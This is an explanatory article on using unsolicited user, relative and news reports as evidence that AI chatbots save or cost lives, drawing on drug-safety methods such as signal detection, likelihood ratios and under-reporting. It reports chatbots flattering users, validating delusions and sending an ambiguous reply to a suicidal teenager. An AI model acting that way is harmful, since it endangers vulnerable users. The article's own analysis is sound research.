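# Using unsolicited user reports as evidence of rare, life-or-death effects of AI systems

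## What unsolicited reports are and why rare effects depend on them

An unsolicited report is one in which a user, relative or clinician describes an effect that nobody asked them about. Drug regulators have used such reports for decades to notice rare harms of medicines. People now volunteer similar reports about AI chatbots, and some of these reports concern life-or-death effects.

One unsolicited report comes from an anonymous software engineer who had decided to end her life, confided only in ChatGPT and showed it her suicide note. The chatbot disputed the note point by point, drawing on what she had told it in earlier conversations, and she credits it with saving her. Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, retells the story in Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025). Another report concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst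 who died by suicide. She too had told only ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, not her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that the chatbot kept Sophie from opening up to other people, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

The vocabulary for describing these reports comes from pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines after approval. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024) limits spontaneous reports to suspected adverse reactions and excludes anything from a study or other organised data collection. A wider definition is more useful for chatbots, because people volunteer accounts of rescue as well as harm, and some do so in surveys about other things. 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* describes 30 Replika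 users who wrote in such a survey, unasked, that the companion app had stopped them from attempting suicide. The engineer's account is a first-hand report because it comes from the affected person, while Reiley's is second-hand.

A signal is a pattern in reports that suggests a new effect and justifies investigation, but does not prove the effect exists. Exposure is how many people used a system and for how long, and it is the denominator of any rate. The background rate is how often an outcome occurs in comparable people regardless of the system. The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person without the system, such as whether the engineer would have lived through that day or whether Rottenberg would have told her parents.

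Drug safety monitoring uses reports to identify possible harms, which are then investigated with other studies. Staff who screen the reports look for a pattern, then check whether the documents behind it support a possible causal link. If they do, a committee ranks this "signal" by urgency and assesses it against all other available evidence, including clinical studies and the scientific literature. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* explains that a signal does not by itself mean that the medicine caused the event, because the patient's illness or another medicine could have done so. The committee may decide that nothing more is needed, ask the manufacturer for a new safety study, or restrict the medicine. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), a paper on "AI psychosis", proposes adapting one such reporting system, the UK's Yellow Card scheme, to mental health harms from AI.

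Medicine safety monitoring is mostly used to look for harm. The European Medicines Agency accepts in principle that a signal can concern events "either adverse or beneficial", but it considers only adverse ones when monitoring its own database of reports. This makes sense for medicines, because trials have measured the benefit before the product goes on sale. After that, information about risk keeps accumulating while the data on benefit change little, as Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024) point out in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. ChatGPT had not been through a suicide prevention trial when people began to confide in it. Claims of rescue and claims of harm therefore start with equal standing and need the same scrutiny.

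### Why tests before release miss rare effects

The trials that precede a medicine's approval are small compared with its later use. *A review of methods used in assessing non-serious adverse drug events* reports that regulators have considered 300 to 600 patients followed for six months, or 100 followed for a year, potentially adequate for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. Hammad and colleagues note that most trials of whether a drug works include too few patients to settle questions of safety.

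A short calculation gives the size of the gap. Suppose that nobody among *n* people suffers some event, and that each of them had the same independent probability *p* of suffering it. The chance of seeing no events at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest *p* that still fits the result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. For small *p*, solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *np* ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and so

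*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if no patient dies in a series of 600, the true death rate could still be as high as 1 in 200. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were claiming zero deaths in their series of operations, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients. The rule assumes that the investigators would have noticed an event, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "no serious adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly anyone looked, and for how long.

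The rule can be rearranged to give the number of people needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case: *n* ≈ 3/*p*. For an effect that occurs in 1 user in 100,000, that is about 300,000 users. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* used this form of the rule to plan a study of a Chinese herbal injection. With an expected reaction rate of 0.079%, the study needed about 3,800 patients to be reasonably sure of seeing at least one case. The target was set at 20,000 because one case would provide little information about the rate or who was at risk.

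A single case is even weaker evidence when the outcome also happens without the product. Suppose an outcome normally affects 10 in 100,000 people each year, and a chatbot raises that to 11. By the standard formula, a year-long trial would need more than 16 million people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Nobody will run a trial that large, but far more people already use chatbots. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 900 million. If 1 in 100,000 of them were affected, that would be 9,000 people.

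Developers usually test models on hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). A failure that occurs once in ten million queries will probably not appear in such a test, but it will occur about a hundred times in every billion queries.

Two newer methods narrow this gap. In one, OpenAI replays past conversations with a model it has not yet released, regenerates the next reply, and counts the bad replies to forecast how often they will occur after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on about 1.3 million conversations, in which the median forecast across 20 kinds of misbehaviour was off by a factor of 1.5. The lowest rate the method can measure is about 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's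 *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Jones and colleagues estimate how likely each test query is to draw out a bad reply, even if it didn't on the first try, and extrapolate how high the largest of those probabilities will be with more queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk across 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

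Both methods measure what a model writes, not whether a user died or a death was averted, perhaps after months of conversation. Trials with live users get closer, but they are small and tend to measure whether people like the model's replies. That is a poor guide to whether the replies are good for them, especially for someone with a delusion. Before an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company's offline evaluations "generally looked good" and the small number of users who tried the new version in comparison tests seemed to like it.

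The first evidence of an AI system's rare effects on people is likely to come after release, often from the people affected. However, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) judges that monitoring based on user complaints and serious incidents is unlikely to suffice on its own, and recommends active monitoring alongside it.

### Four questions that get run together

Arguments about these reports tend to mix up four questions: whether the event happened, whether the AI caused it, how often such events occur, and whether the benefits outweigh the harms across all users. A report can help answer the first two, but it provides very little evidence about the third and almost none about the fourth.

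Whether the event happened is the easiest question to check, at least for harms, because a death leaves official records. Rottenberg also left a chat log, which shows that ChatGPT recommended the 988 crisis line to her, though it is unclear whether she contacted it. A rescue is harder to confirm because, even if the conversation survives, the event in question is a death that did not happen. Some stories are false. Speaking of Suicide mentions a viral account of ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack, which turned out to be a hoax that ChatGPT had written.

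As evidence of cause, a report can provide the order of events, the exact words of the exchange and the person's own explanation of what they did next, but it cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot. People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis also already differ from other users, and this difference can make the chatbot seem to cause effects it didn't cause, a problem known as confounding. Hammad and colleagues give a parallel from medicine. Doctors are more likely to prescribe an antidepressant when a patient's depression is worse, so suicidal thoughts that come from the depression can seem to come from the drug. Claims of benefit have the same problem, because people seek help at their worst moments and many would have felt somewhat better afterwards whatever they had done.

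Estimating how often an event happens requires a denominator and the reporting probability, which is the chance that an event leads to a report. By December 2025, Freedenthal had counted 11 suicides that public accounts linked to chatbot use. In a single week, about 1.2 million people showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Dividing the first number by the second doesn't give a meaningful rate, because the share of such deaths that become public is unknown. The total would be about 110 if one in ten became public and 11,000 if one in a thousand did, and it would still be unclear how many of those people would have died anyway. Verified reports establish a useful minimum number of events, but not a rate. Morrin and colleagues accordingly describe their 185 accounts of harm, collected by the support group the Human Line Project, as "preliminary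 signal detection".

Comparing the benefits with the harms requires both rates and a judgement about how to weigh a life saved against a life lost or a mind damaged. The engineer and Reiley could both be right, and proving one claim would not weaken the other. Proving both would still not show whether chatbots prevent more deaths than they contribute to.

Courts and developers need to answer different questions. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes a mother who is suing OpenAI, claiming that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. A court in such a case has to decide what caused one person's death. A developer can choose between two safeguards without settling that case, but needs some idea of how many people each would help and how many it would drive away.

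### How much a report weighs

A report is evidence for an effect only as far as it is likelier to appear if the effect is real than if it is not. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the effect is real) / P(report, if the effect is not real)

Multiplying the prior odds by the ratio gives the new odds. Someone who thinks an effect has a 10% chance of being real puts the odds at 1 to 9. A report with a ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 9, or about a 31% chance. A report with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, even if it is emotionally powerful.

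With hundreds of millions of people using chatbots, some will report almost any given effect, whether or not it is real. Suppose chatbots never save anyone's life, but each year one user in ten million sincerely believes one did, or makes the story up. Among 900 million users, that produces about 90 reports a year, and the chance of there being none is effectively zero. At least one report is also certain if chatbots do save lives. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the mere existence of such a report is not evidence that chatbots save lives. The same reasoning applies to the mere existence of a report that blames a chatbot for a death or a psychosis.

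The same story would be much stronger evidence if it came from a small group. In a pilot programme with 200 users, the chance of receiving a false report at that rate would be about 1 in 50,000. If a real effect led one user in 2,000 to report it, the chance of a report would be nearly 1 in 10, or nearly 5,000 times as high. People form their intuitions about testimony in settings more like the pilot, which may be why a single account from a vast population seems like stronger evidence than it is.

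In a large population, reports count as evidence only because of how many there are and what they contain. Suppose a chatbot has 900 million users, and 900 reports arrive in a year when error and invention should have produced 90. The excess would need explaining. But the figure of 90 assumes one false report per ten million users, which is a guess. If the true rate is one per million, a chatbot with no effect would also produce 900 reports. Much of the work in using reports is estimating the rate of false ones.

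A report's details count for more when they would be rare in a mistaken report. For example, a log in which a user describes a plan, receives a reply, and writes an hour later that the reply made her put the plan aside is stronger evidence than general gratitude, because people who would have recovered anyway are less likely to have such a log. Sincerity is weaker evidence than it seems. Freedenthal has spoken with more than one person who said ChatGPT helped them, and believes them. That makes invention unlikely, but an honest person can still be wrong about what would have happened otherwise.

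The likelihood ratios of several reports can be multiplied together only if the reports are independent. Two independent reports with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 16. News coverage and lawsuits break that independence because they prompt people to come forward and can supply the story those people tell. In pharmacovigilance, the resulting rise in reports is called stimulated reporting. A tenth account that follows the plot of a widely read article may have a ratio close to 1, since the article could have prompted it whether or not the effect exists.

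## Where reports come from and whom they leave out

The number of reports about an effect depends on how often the effect occurs and on how likely each case is to produce a report. Leaving aside mistaken and invented reports, the expected number is a simple product:

reports = events × reporting probability

Suppose a chatbot contributes to 200 psychotic episodes in a year and 2% of them lead to a report. That produces four reports, the same number as 20 episodes with a 20% reporting rate. Someone who sees only the number of reports can't tell which case occurred, even though the first involves ten times as many episodes.

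An event is reported only if someone notices what happened, connects it with the chatbot, knows of somewhere to report it, and takes the trouble to do so. The reporting probability is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened. If each chance is 50%, only 1 event in 16 leads to a report. The chances differ between channels, and within a channel they can differ between benefits and harms.

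### App-store reviews and forums

Anyone who has installed an app can rate it and add a few lines of text, and many people do so because of a prompt inside the app. Apple lets an app show the standard rating request up to three times a year, and the developer can time it to follow a conversation the user enjoyed. People with strong feelings are also more likely to write, so one-star and five-star reviews are more common than users' typical experience would suggest. Some reviews are fake, because developers can buy praise for their own apps or complaints about a competitor's, and a story about a saved life is as easy to invent as any other.

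Haque and Rubya (2023), in *An Overview of Chatbot-Based Mobile Mental Health Apps*, analysed 6,245 user reviews of ten mental health chatbot apps. Users could reach the chatbots at any hour, including during a crisis, but even recent chatbots were poor at recognising a crisis. Reviews like these help researchers learn what kinds of things go right and wrong. They are less useful for establishing that a particular crisis happened, because a typical review is short and includes no transcript, and researchers can't ask the reviewer follow-up questions. Relatives are also largely absent, since a bereaved parent is unlikely to think of posting a review in an app store.

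A forum gives people more room to write, and readers who may have had similar experiences. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht et al., 2025) studied the Reddit forum of that name, where more than 27,000 members discuss their relationships with AI companions. The researchers used a language model to classify 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025. It labeled 25.4% of them as describing a clear net benefit to the person's life and 3.0% as describing a net harm. About 6% mentioned better mental health, and some members credited a companion with saving their life. One wrote that without her companion's help the past year would have gone "completely off the rails", and that being there to type the post was a testament to the companion. This could mean that she survived a suicidal crisis, or only that she got her life back in order.

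Several features of the forum raise the ratio of reported benefits to reported harms. Reddit's interface gave the researchers only the top-ranked posts, which other members had voted for. The forum restricts who can take part, and its rules call for a supportive environment. Someone who came to see their companion as harmful would have little reason to stay and post. The forum may also underrepresent users of other products. Replika came up in only 1.6% of posts, possibly because its users have their own forum.

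The classification is uncertain too. When the researchers repeated it with a second language model, the two models agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.52 on the single-choice questions. In the study, 71.0% of posts mentioned no negative effects, but this is weak evidence of safety because the largest group of posts, about a fifth, consisted of pictures, mostly of members and their companions. People sharing pictures have little reason to mention harm.

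### Support groups and regulators

People usually find a support group because something has gone wrong. One such group, the Human Line Project, has a form on its website for describing what happened. The version for relatives and friends includes a question about the type of harm. The options range from anxiety and isolation to arrest and death, and none of them is a benefit.

The 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed came from this form. The group received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026, and the researchers removed duplicates, empty forms and those with too little detail. That left 95 first-hand reports and 90 second-hand ones, of which 67 came from first-degree relatives or current partners. Pairs of clinicians coded the text and found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 reports (55.1%). In about half of those, the chatbot had validated the person's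 beliefs. Thirty-nine reports mentioned a hospital admission, and four, all second-hand, described a death by suicide.

The clinicians often disagreed about whether a text described a delusion. They chose the same code for 70.8% of reports, but some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

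A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 1.00 for death by suicide, 0.52 for delusions, and 0.44 for whether the chatbot encouraged harm. The value for delusions implies that two raters choosing codes at their usual rates would have agreed on about 39% of reports by chance. Short written accounts are therefore a better record of concrete events than of a person's state of mind or the chatbot's part in it.

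First-hand and second-hand reports gave very different pictures:

| Feature | First-hand (95 reports) | Second-hand (90 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI was conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Used the chatbot for emotional support | 30.5% | 5.6% |
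| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Some of these gaps come from the questions on the form. The second-hand version had direct questions about isolation and whether the person had described the AI as conscious, but none about earlier diagnoses. More than half of the first-hand reports mentioned a previous diagnosis, but someone who read only the second-hand reports might conclude that chatbots mostly harm people with no psychiatric history.

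Other gaps probably reflect what each person could notice. A wife may see that her husband has stopped seeing his friends without knowing what the chatbot has written to him, while he has read every reply but may not recognise that his beliefs have become delusional. Morrin and colleagues add that relatives may be more likely to report the more severe or conspicuous cases, so their reports and those from users may describe different kinds of episode.

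Regulators receive far fewer accounts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, takes complaints about almost any business. Its process suits people who feel cheated, but someone whose relative is in a psychiatric ward may never think of using it. Journalists have used public records to find out what people told the agency about AI. Wired found at least seven complaints since November 2022 alleging that ChatGPT had caused severe delusions, paranoia or emotional crises, according to *Several users reportedly complain to FTC that ChatGPT is causing psychological harm*. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* describes about 200 complaints against major AI companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. The main subjects included deceptive practices, poor service and sexual content.

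Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, which draws on its own records request, reports that about 700 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. Seven complaints from that many users would be one per 100 million. That is not a plausible estimate of how often people have a crisis linked to ChatGPT, since the Human Line Project collected 185 usable accounts of harm in six months, more than two thirds of them involving ChatGPT. The difference probably reflects where people turn when a relative falls ill. A low number of complaints to a regulator is therefore very weak evidence that a product is safe.

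### News stories and lawsuits

Editors choose stories they expect readers to care about, so a death is more likely to become news than a month of poor mental health. For *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026) searched Google News for articles that combined terms for chatbots with words such as "suicide", "psychosis" and "hospitalization". They kept 71 articles, which covered 36 cases. Of the 61 articles for which they could code an outcome, 35 concerned a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospital admission.

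These figures count articles, so a death that several newspapers covered counts several times. This matters most when the figures could be mistaken for facts about users. Among articles about minors, 90.5% described a fatal outcome, compared with 48.6% of articles about adults. The difference may only reflect that newspapers report teenagers' deaths but usually not their hospital admissions, so it doesn't show that chatbots are deadlier for teenagers.

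The articles gave readers little information for judging cause. Chung and colleagues recorded a type of evidence for 61 of the 71 articles. The main evidence was chat logs or screenshots in 34 of those 61, and a police or medical document in one. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly mentioned an alternative explanation. More than half gave no information about the person's mental health history, which is often the first thing a psychiatrist would want to know.

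The sample also excludes rescues, because the researchers searched for words that describe harm and kept only articles about someone whose mental health had deteriorated. That was a reasonable way to study coverage of harm, but the absence of saved lives from the results is not evidence that AI systems rarely or never save them.

Much of this coverage comes from lawsuits. Chung and colleagues coded legal action for 45 articles, 42 of which referred to a lawsuit. They point out that a legal complaint gives journalists a ready narrative, identifiable people and documents such as chat transcripts. A newspaper story and a lawsuit about the same death therefore often amount to a single report.

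To bring a lawsuit, an injured person or a family needs legal standing, a lawyer who thinks the case could succeed and, in practice, some record of the conversations. Courts can order companies to hand over more of that record, which no other outside channel can do. But a complaint is one side's argument, and its author selects the passages that support it. Lawsuits leave out families who lack evidence, money or the will to spend years in court. They also leave out people whose lives an AI system saved, since those people have no grounds to sue.

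### What developers hear

Developers receive reports that outsiders never see. Users rate individual replies, write to customer support and address staff on social media. A developer can often compare such a message with the conversation it describes, so this may be the best channel for checking what the chatbot wrote. But its coverage is poor. A rating usually records whether the user liked a reply, and it arrives before anyone knows what the user did next. Relatives may not know that the account exists.

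Outsiders also depend on what the company chooses to publish. In its notice retiring several older models, OpenAI (2026) said it had earlier restored one of them, GPT-4o, after "clear feedback from a subset of Plus and Pro users" (Plus and Pro are paid plans). It did not say how many users were in that subset. OpenAI also offers Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen when a conversation raises a serious concern about self-harm. The company told NPR that adoption had been good but did not share any figures.

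### The same chatbot, different answers

The forum, the support group and the news search produced almost opposite pictures of what AI chatbots do to people:

| Collection | What could enter it | Benefit | Harm | Deaths by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | Popular posts in a forum for people with AI companions | 25.4% of posts (net benefit) | 3.0% of posts (net harm) | No figure |
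| Morrin and colleagues | Accounts of harm sent to a support group | None possible | All reports | 4 of 185 reports |
| Chung and colleagues | News articles about psychiatric harm | None possible | All articles | 35 of 61 articles with a coded outcome |

The product explains little of this difference. The three collections had different writers and audiences, but ChatGPT was the most common chatbot in all of them. It accounts for 68.1% of the support group's reports and 71.8% of the news articles. The forum's members mentioned relationships with OpenAI's systems in 36.7% of posts, far more often than relationships with dedicated companion apps.

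The channel affects which types of harm are reported, as well as the balance between harm and benefit. Suicide appears in about 2% of the support group's reports and 57% of the news articles with a coded outcome. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot-related crisis ends in death. The forum's moderators ban discussion of whether AI is conscious on the grounds that it derails conversation, so a member who came to believe that AI is conscious would have to keep quiet about it or post somewhere else. In the Human Line Project reports, that belief was the most common theme among people with delusions, appearing in 46.1% of those cases.

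Collecting more reports through the same channel would not fix this, because a larger sample reduces random error but not selection bias. If the Human Line Project received 10,000 reports through the same form, its percentages would be more precise, but it would still have no reports of benefit.

### How publicity changes the count

The probability that an event is reported can also change over time within one channel. If publicity raises it from 1% to 4%, the number of reports quadruples with no change in the number of events. The clearest example involving claimed benefits is #keep4o, a user campaign to get OpenAI to keep GPT-4o available.

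OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after protests. It announced the model's final retirement on 29 January 2026 and retired it on 13 February. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts on X that used the protest campaign's hashtag between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting surged around the first removal, rose quickly again after the retirement announcement and peaked around the retirement. People were responding to the loss of the model, and there is no reason to think it had become more helpful in the weeks when they posted most.

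Counting posts also overstates the number of witnesses, because the posts came from 6,270 accounts, at almost ten posts per account. Of the 57,419 posts with enough content to classify, 22,879 gave an explicit reason for keeping the model, and 8,403 of these cited trust, emotional support or the user's relationship with it. Wu had no separate category for saved lives, so the size of the campaign can't be used to count rescues.

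Some posts did make claims of that kind. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts over the first nine days. One user wrote that GPT-4o "saved me from anxiety and depression". Lai cautions that people write such posts for a public audience and may heighten their grief or attachment for effect. Users facing the loss of the model also had a practical reason to describe its benefits as strongly as they could. Some of the posts may still be true stories that nobody would have told without the campaign.

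The campaign later collected testimony. The #Keep4o Community (2026) sent OpenAI a case file that cites a library of more than 1,300 personal accounts, with claims ranging from overcoming insomnia to reducing or stopping medication. The community was asking OpenAI to restore access for paying users, so someone who thought that GPT-4o had harmed them would have had little reason to contribute. The file also cites an analysis of 61,846 posts, the same number that Wu collected over the same months, so anyone combining evidence from the two documents should be careful not to count those posts twice.

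The campaign shows that some people valued GPT-4o intensely, but not how common that was. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it said 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that meant 0.1% of 900 million users, it would be 900,000 people, and the number of accounts in Wu's collection would be less than 1% of that. The campaign also doesn't show that the model had the effects its supporters described. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (March 2026) found no earlier study that had measured the claims behind the campaign. Finding out whether people fared worse after the retirement would require data on outcomes.

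News and litigation can also prompt reports of harm. In August 2025 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that accounts of people losing touch with reality after intense chatbot use had gone viral in recent weeks under the label "AI psychosis". The earliest responses in the Human Line Project study date from the same month. The publicity may have led more people to the form and changed how families understood what had happened. For example, a mother who had thought of her son's breakdown as mania could now call it "AI psychosis", a name that links it to the chatbot.

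A label can help a family recognise a real cause they had missed, but it can also lead them to blame a chatbot that their son turned to only after he fell ill. Publicity therefore tends to bring in both more true reports and more mistaken ones. By making people more likely to report real events, it can bring the number of true reports closer to the number of events. But when two periods or products received different amounts of attention, a difference in their report counts may not reflect a difference in risk.

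### Who never reports

Even a mature reporting system misses most events. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that measured how many drug reactions found by other means had also reached a spontaneous reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

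Under-reporting varies too much between studies to justify using the 94% figure to multiply every count of reports by about 17. The middle half of the studies found under-reporting of between 82% and 98%, so the proper multiplier could be less than 6 or as high as 50. The multiplier is even harder to estimate for chatbots. Doctors are trained to consider whether a drug has made a patient ill, and they have an established place to report it, but few routinely ask what a patient has been discussing with a chatbot.

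If someone has died by suicide, only other people can report the case, and they have to know about the chatbot. Someone in the middle of a delusion may not believe that anything is wrong, and might even report a benefit, such as the chatbot's help with a great scientific discovery. In the Human Line Project reports, all eight people described as having recovered were writing about themselves, and some may have been able to write in only because they had recovered. People who live alone are also easy to miss, since nobody may notice the illness or the conversations. If heavy chatbot use isolates people, it also leaves fewer people around them who could report the effect.

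Sophie Rottenberg's death shows how easily a link to a chatbot can stay hidden. She had kept her suicidal thoughts from her therapist and her parents, although her father is a psychologist who studies depression. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in an essay excerpted in the AI Incident Database that the family spent hours going through Sophie's journals and voice memos after she died in February 2025. They found her ChatGPT conversations in July, when Sophie's best friend visited and asked to see her laptop. The log ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Reiley told Crisis Now that she had not thought to look there.

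If the friend hadn't asked, or Sophie had deleted the log, her death would probably have remained a suicide with no known connection to AI. Even after the discovery, most of the usual channels could have missed it. Her parents decided not to sue, so no court file exists. According to Connecticut Public (2026), Reiley doesn't believe ChatGPT caused the death, although she thinks her daughter might be alive if Sophie hadn't been able to confide in it. Given that view, Reiley might not have thought a form for reporting harm caused by AI was the right place to report the death. The case became widely known partly because she is a journalist.

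Alice Carrier's family and friends also learned about her conversations with a chatbot only after her death, when they looked at her phone, according to CP24's *A young woman's final exchange with an AI chatbot* (2025). They had long known that she was struggling, but not what the chatbot was writing to her in her final hours. Her girlfriend, Gabrielle Rogers, says that the chatbot "definitely did not help" but does not claim that it killed her. In both cases the evidence survived on a device that someone could open and thought to search, and nobody knows how many similar logs remain unread.

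Rescues can also go unreported. The software engineer who showed ChatGPT her suicide note had told no one else about her plan, so if she had kept silent afterwards, no relative could have reported the rescue for her. Shame keeps many survivors of a suicidal crisis from discussing it, and a rescue leaves no death to investigate. But unlike someone who died, a rescued person can choose to report what happened.

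Unequal reporting rates can reverse the apparent balance of harm and benefit. Suppose that in one year a chatbot contributes to 300 deaths and prevents 100. Of the people it saved, 10% tell their story publicly, but only 1% of the deaths lead to a report, because a relative has to find the conversations first. The public then sees 10 reports of saved lives and 3 of deaths, even though the chatbot contributed to three times as many deaths as it prevented.

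The general relation is:

benefit reports / harm reports = (benefits / harms) × (reporting probability of benefits / reporting probability of harms)

In the example, multiplying the true ratio of 1 to 3 by 10 gives 3.3. Suppose that a series of lawsuits leads more families to search their relatives' phones, and the reporting probability for deaths rises to 10%. The next year, there are 30 reports of deaths and 10 of saved lives. Journalists might describe a tenfold increase in deaths, although the chatbot contributed to the same number as before.

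The same relation shows how much selection would overturn a result. In the Reddit study, posts describing a net benefit outnumbered those describing a net harm by about 8.5 to 1. If members who benefited overall were more than 8.5 times as likely to end up in the sample as those who were harmed overall, net harm was the more common experience. A gap of that size is possible in a supportive forum where the researchers saw only the most popular posts. In the middle half of the drug studies that Hazell and Shakir reviewed, the share of reactions that people reported ranged from 2% to 18%, a ninefold difference.

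## Judging a single report

A count of reports is only as reliable as the decisions about which ones to include. Drug safety staff first write down what qualifies as a case. They then check that each report describes an actual person, product, event and date, merge duplicates, and look for records. Finally, they rate how likely it is that the product caused the event. They leave this rating until the end because an assessor who has already decided what the product does may stretch the definition of a case to include a weak report.

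### What a report must contain

A case definition is a written list of criteria that a report must meet. In a separate article in *The Lancet Psychiatry*, Morrin and colleagues proposed replacing the term "AI psychosis" with "AI-associated delusions". The Substack writer valethrum summarises their definition in *We Build Around It* as delusional beliefs whose content, conviction or evolution is associated in time with sustained use of AI. The definition requires a link in time but not a causal one, so two reviewers can agree that a report is a case and still disagree about whether the chatbot was to blame. They would also need to settle how much use is "sustained" and how to recognise a delusion from a short text. The clinicians who read the Human Line Project reports often could not agree on the second question.

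Claims of rescue need an equally strict definition. The definition might require that the person had decided to attempt suicide within a day, that the conversation came after that decision, and that the person says the conversation changed their mind. "ChatGPT got me through a terrible year" would not qualify. A matching definition of harm would require that a conversation took place in the day before the attempt and that the person or a relative says it contributed.

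The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) lists four things that a report about a medicine must have before a company can submit it: an event, a suspect product, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter. If one is missing, the company should try to obtain it. Initials, or an age and sex, can be enough to make someone identifiable, because the aim is to establish that a particular person exists. Many anonymous posts about chatbots would not establish this.

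The guideline also covers duplicates. If a journal article describes a case the company already has on file, the company should add the article to that file rather than open a new one. Reviewers of chatbot reports can match accounts of the same death by age, place, date and product. They can also compare quoted messages, because two accounts that quote the same unusual sentence from a chatbot are probably about the same person.

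A report about a chatbot needs details that a report about a drug does not. A tablet has the same ingredients this year as last year, but a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its name. A useful report would therefore include:

- the model, its version and any mode the user had selected
- whether memory was on, and any custom instructions or persona
- how long the person had used the system, for how many hours a day, and when that changed
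- the full conversation with times, including any crisis-line message that appeared
- when the symptoms began, and what other help or treatment the person had

Reports often leave out even the first of these. After Orenstein described in *ChatGPT sent me to the ER* how the chatbot may have saved him from a catastrophe, a reader had to ask whether he had used the "Thinking" model or the basic one. Published research can have the same gap. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed users of the companion app Replika in late 2021. They describe the app as trained with both GPT-3 and GPT-4, but OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until 2023, so it is unclear which model the users were talking to.

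Memory changes what the chatbot writes. If the software engineer had pasted her suicide note into a new account, ChatGPT would have had no earlier conversations to draw on and would probably have written a more generic reply.

The full conversation matters because a reply's meaning can depend on its context. Sewell Setzer III, a teenager, died by suicide after confiding in a companion on the app Character.AI. Bethanie Maples, who led the Replika survey, told an interviewer that to the best of her knowledge the companion had not told him to act. Setzer's mother testified to the US Senate that on his last night he asked the companion what if he could come home to it right now, and it answered, "Please do, my sweet king." She found him minutes later. The Luddite's *A reply to Maples et al.'s reply to our reply* (2026) quotes both accounts. The message on its own is an affectionate invitation,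 but it can look like encouragement to die to someone who has read his earlier messages about suicide.

### Two scales for rating cause

Assessors of drug reports commonly use one of two scales. The WHO-UMC system, from the centre in Uppsala that works with the World Health Organization on drug safety, relies on the assessor's overall judgement. It has six categories:

| Category | Timing | Other causes | What happened on stopping |
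|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible | Cannot explain the event | Response supports a causal link; the event must also be a specific, recognised reaction |
| Probable | Reasonable | Unlikely to explain it | Clinically reasonable response |
| Possible | Reasonable | Could also explain it | Unknown or unclear |
| Unlikely | Makes a link improbable | Provide a plausible explanation | Not required |
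| Conditional | More data needed or under examination | | |
| Unassessable | Information too thin or contradictory, with no way to add to it | | |

Most reports end up as "possible" or "probable". An assessor usually starts with one of those, checks the report against its criteria, and moves up or down a step if the report doesn't meet them. For "certain", the assessor may also want a rechallenge, to see whether the event returns when the patient takes the drug again. WHO-UMC warns that no system of this kind can give an accurate probability, so "probable" does not mean any particular percentage.

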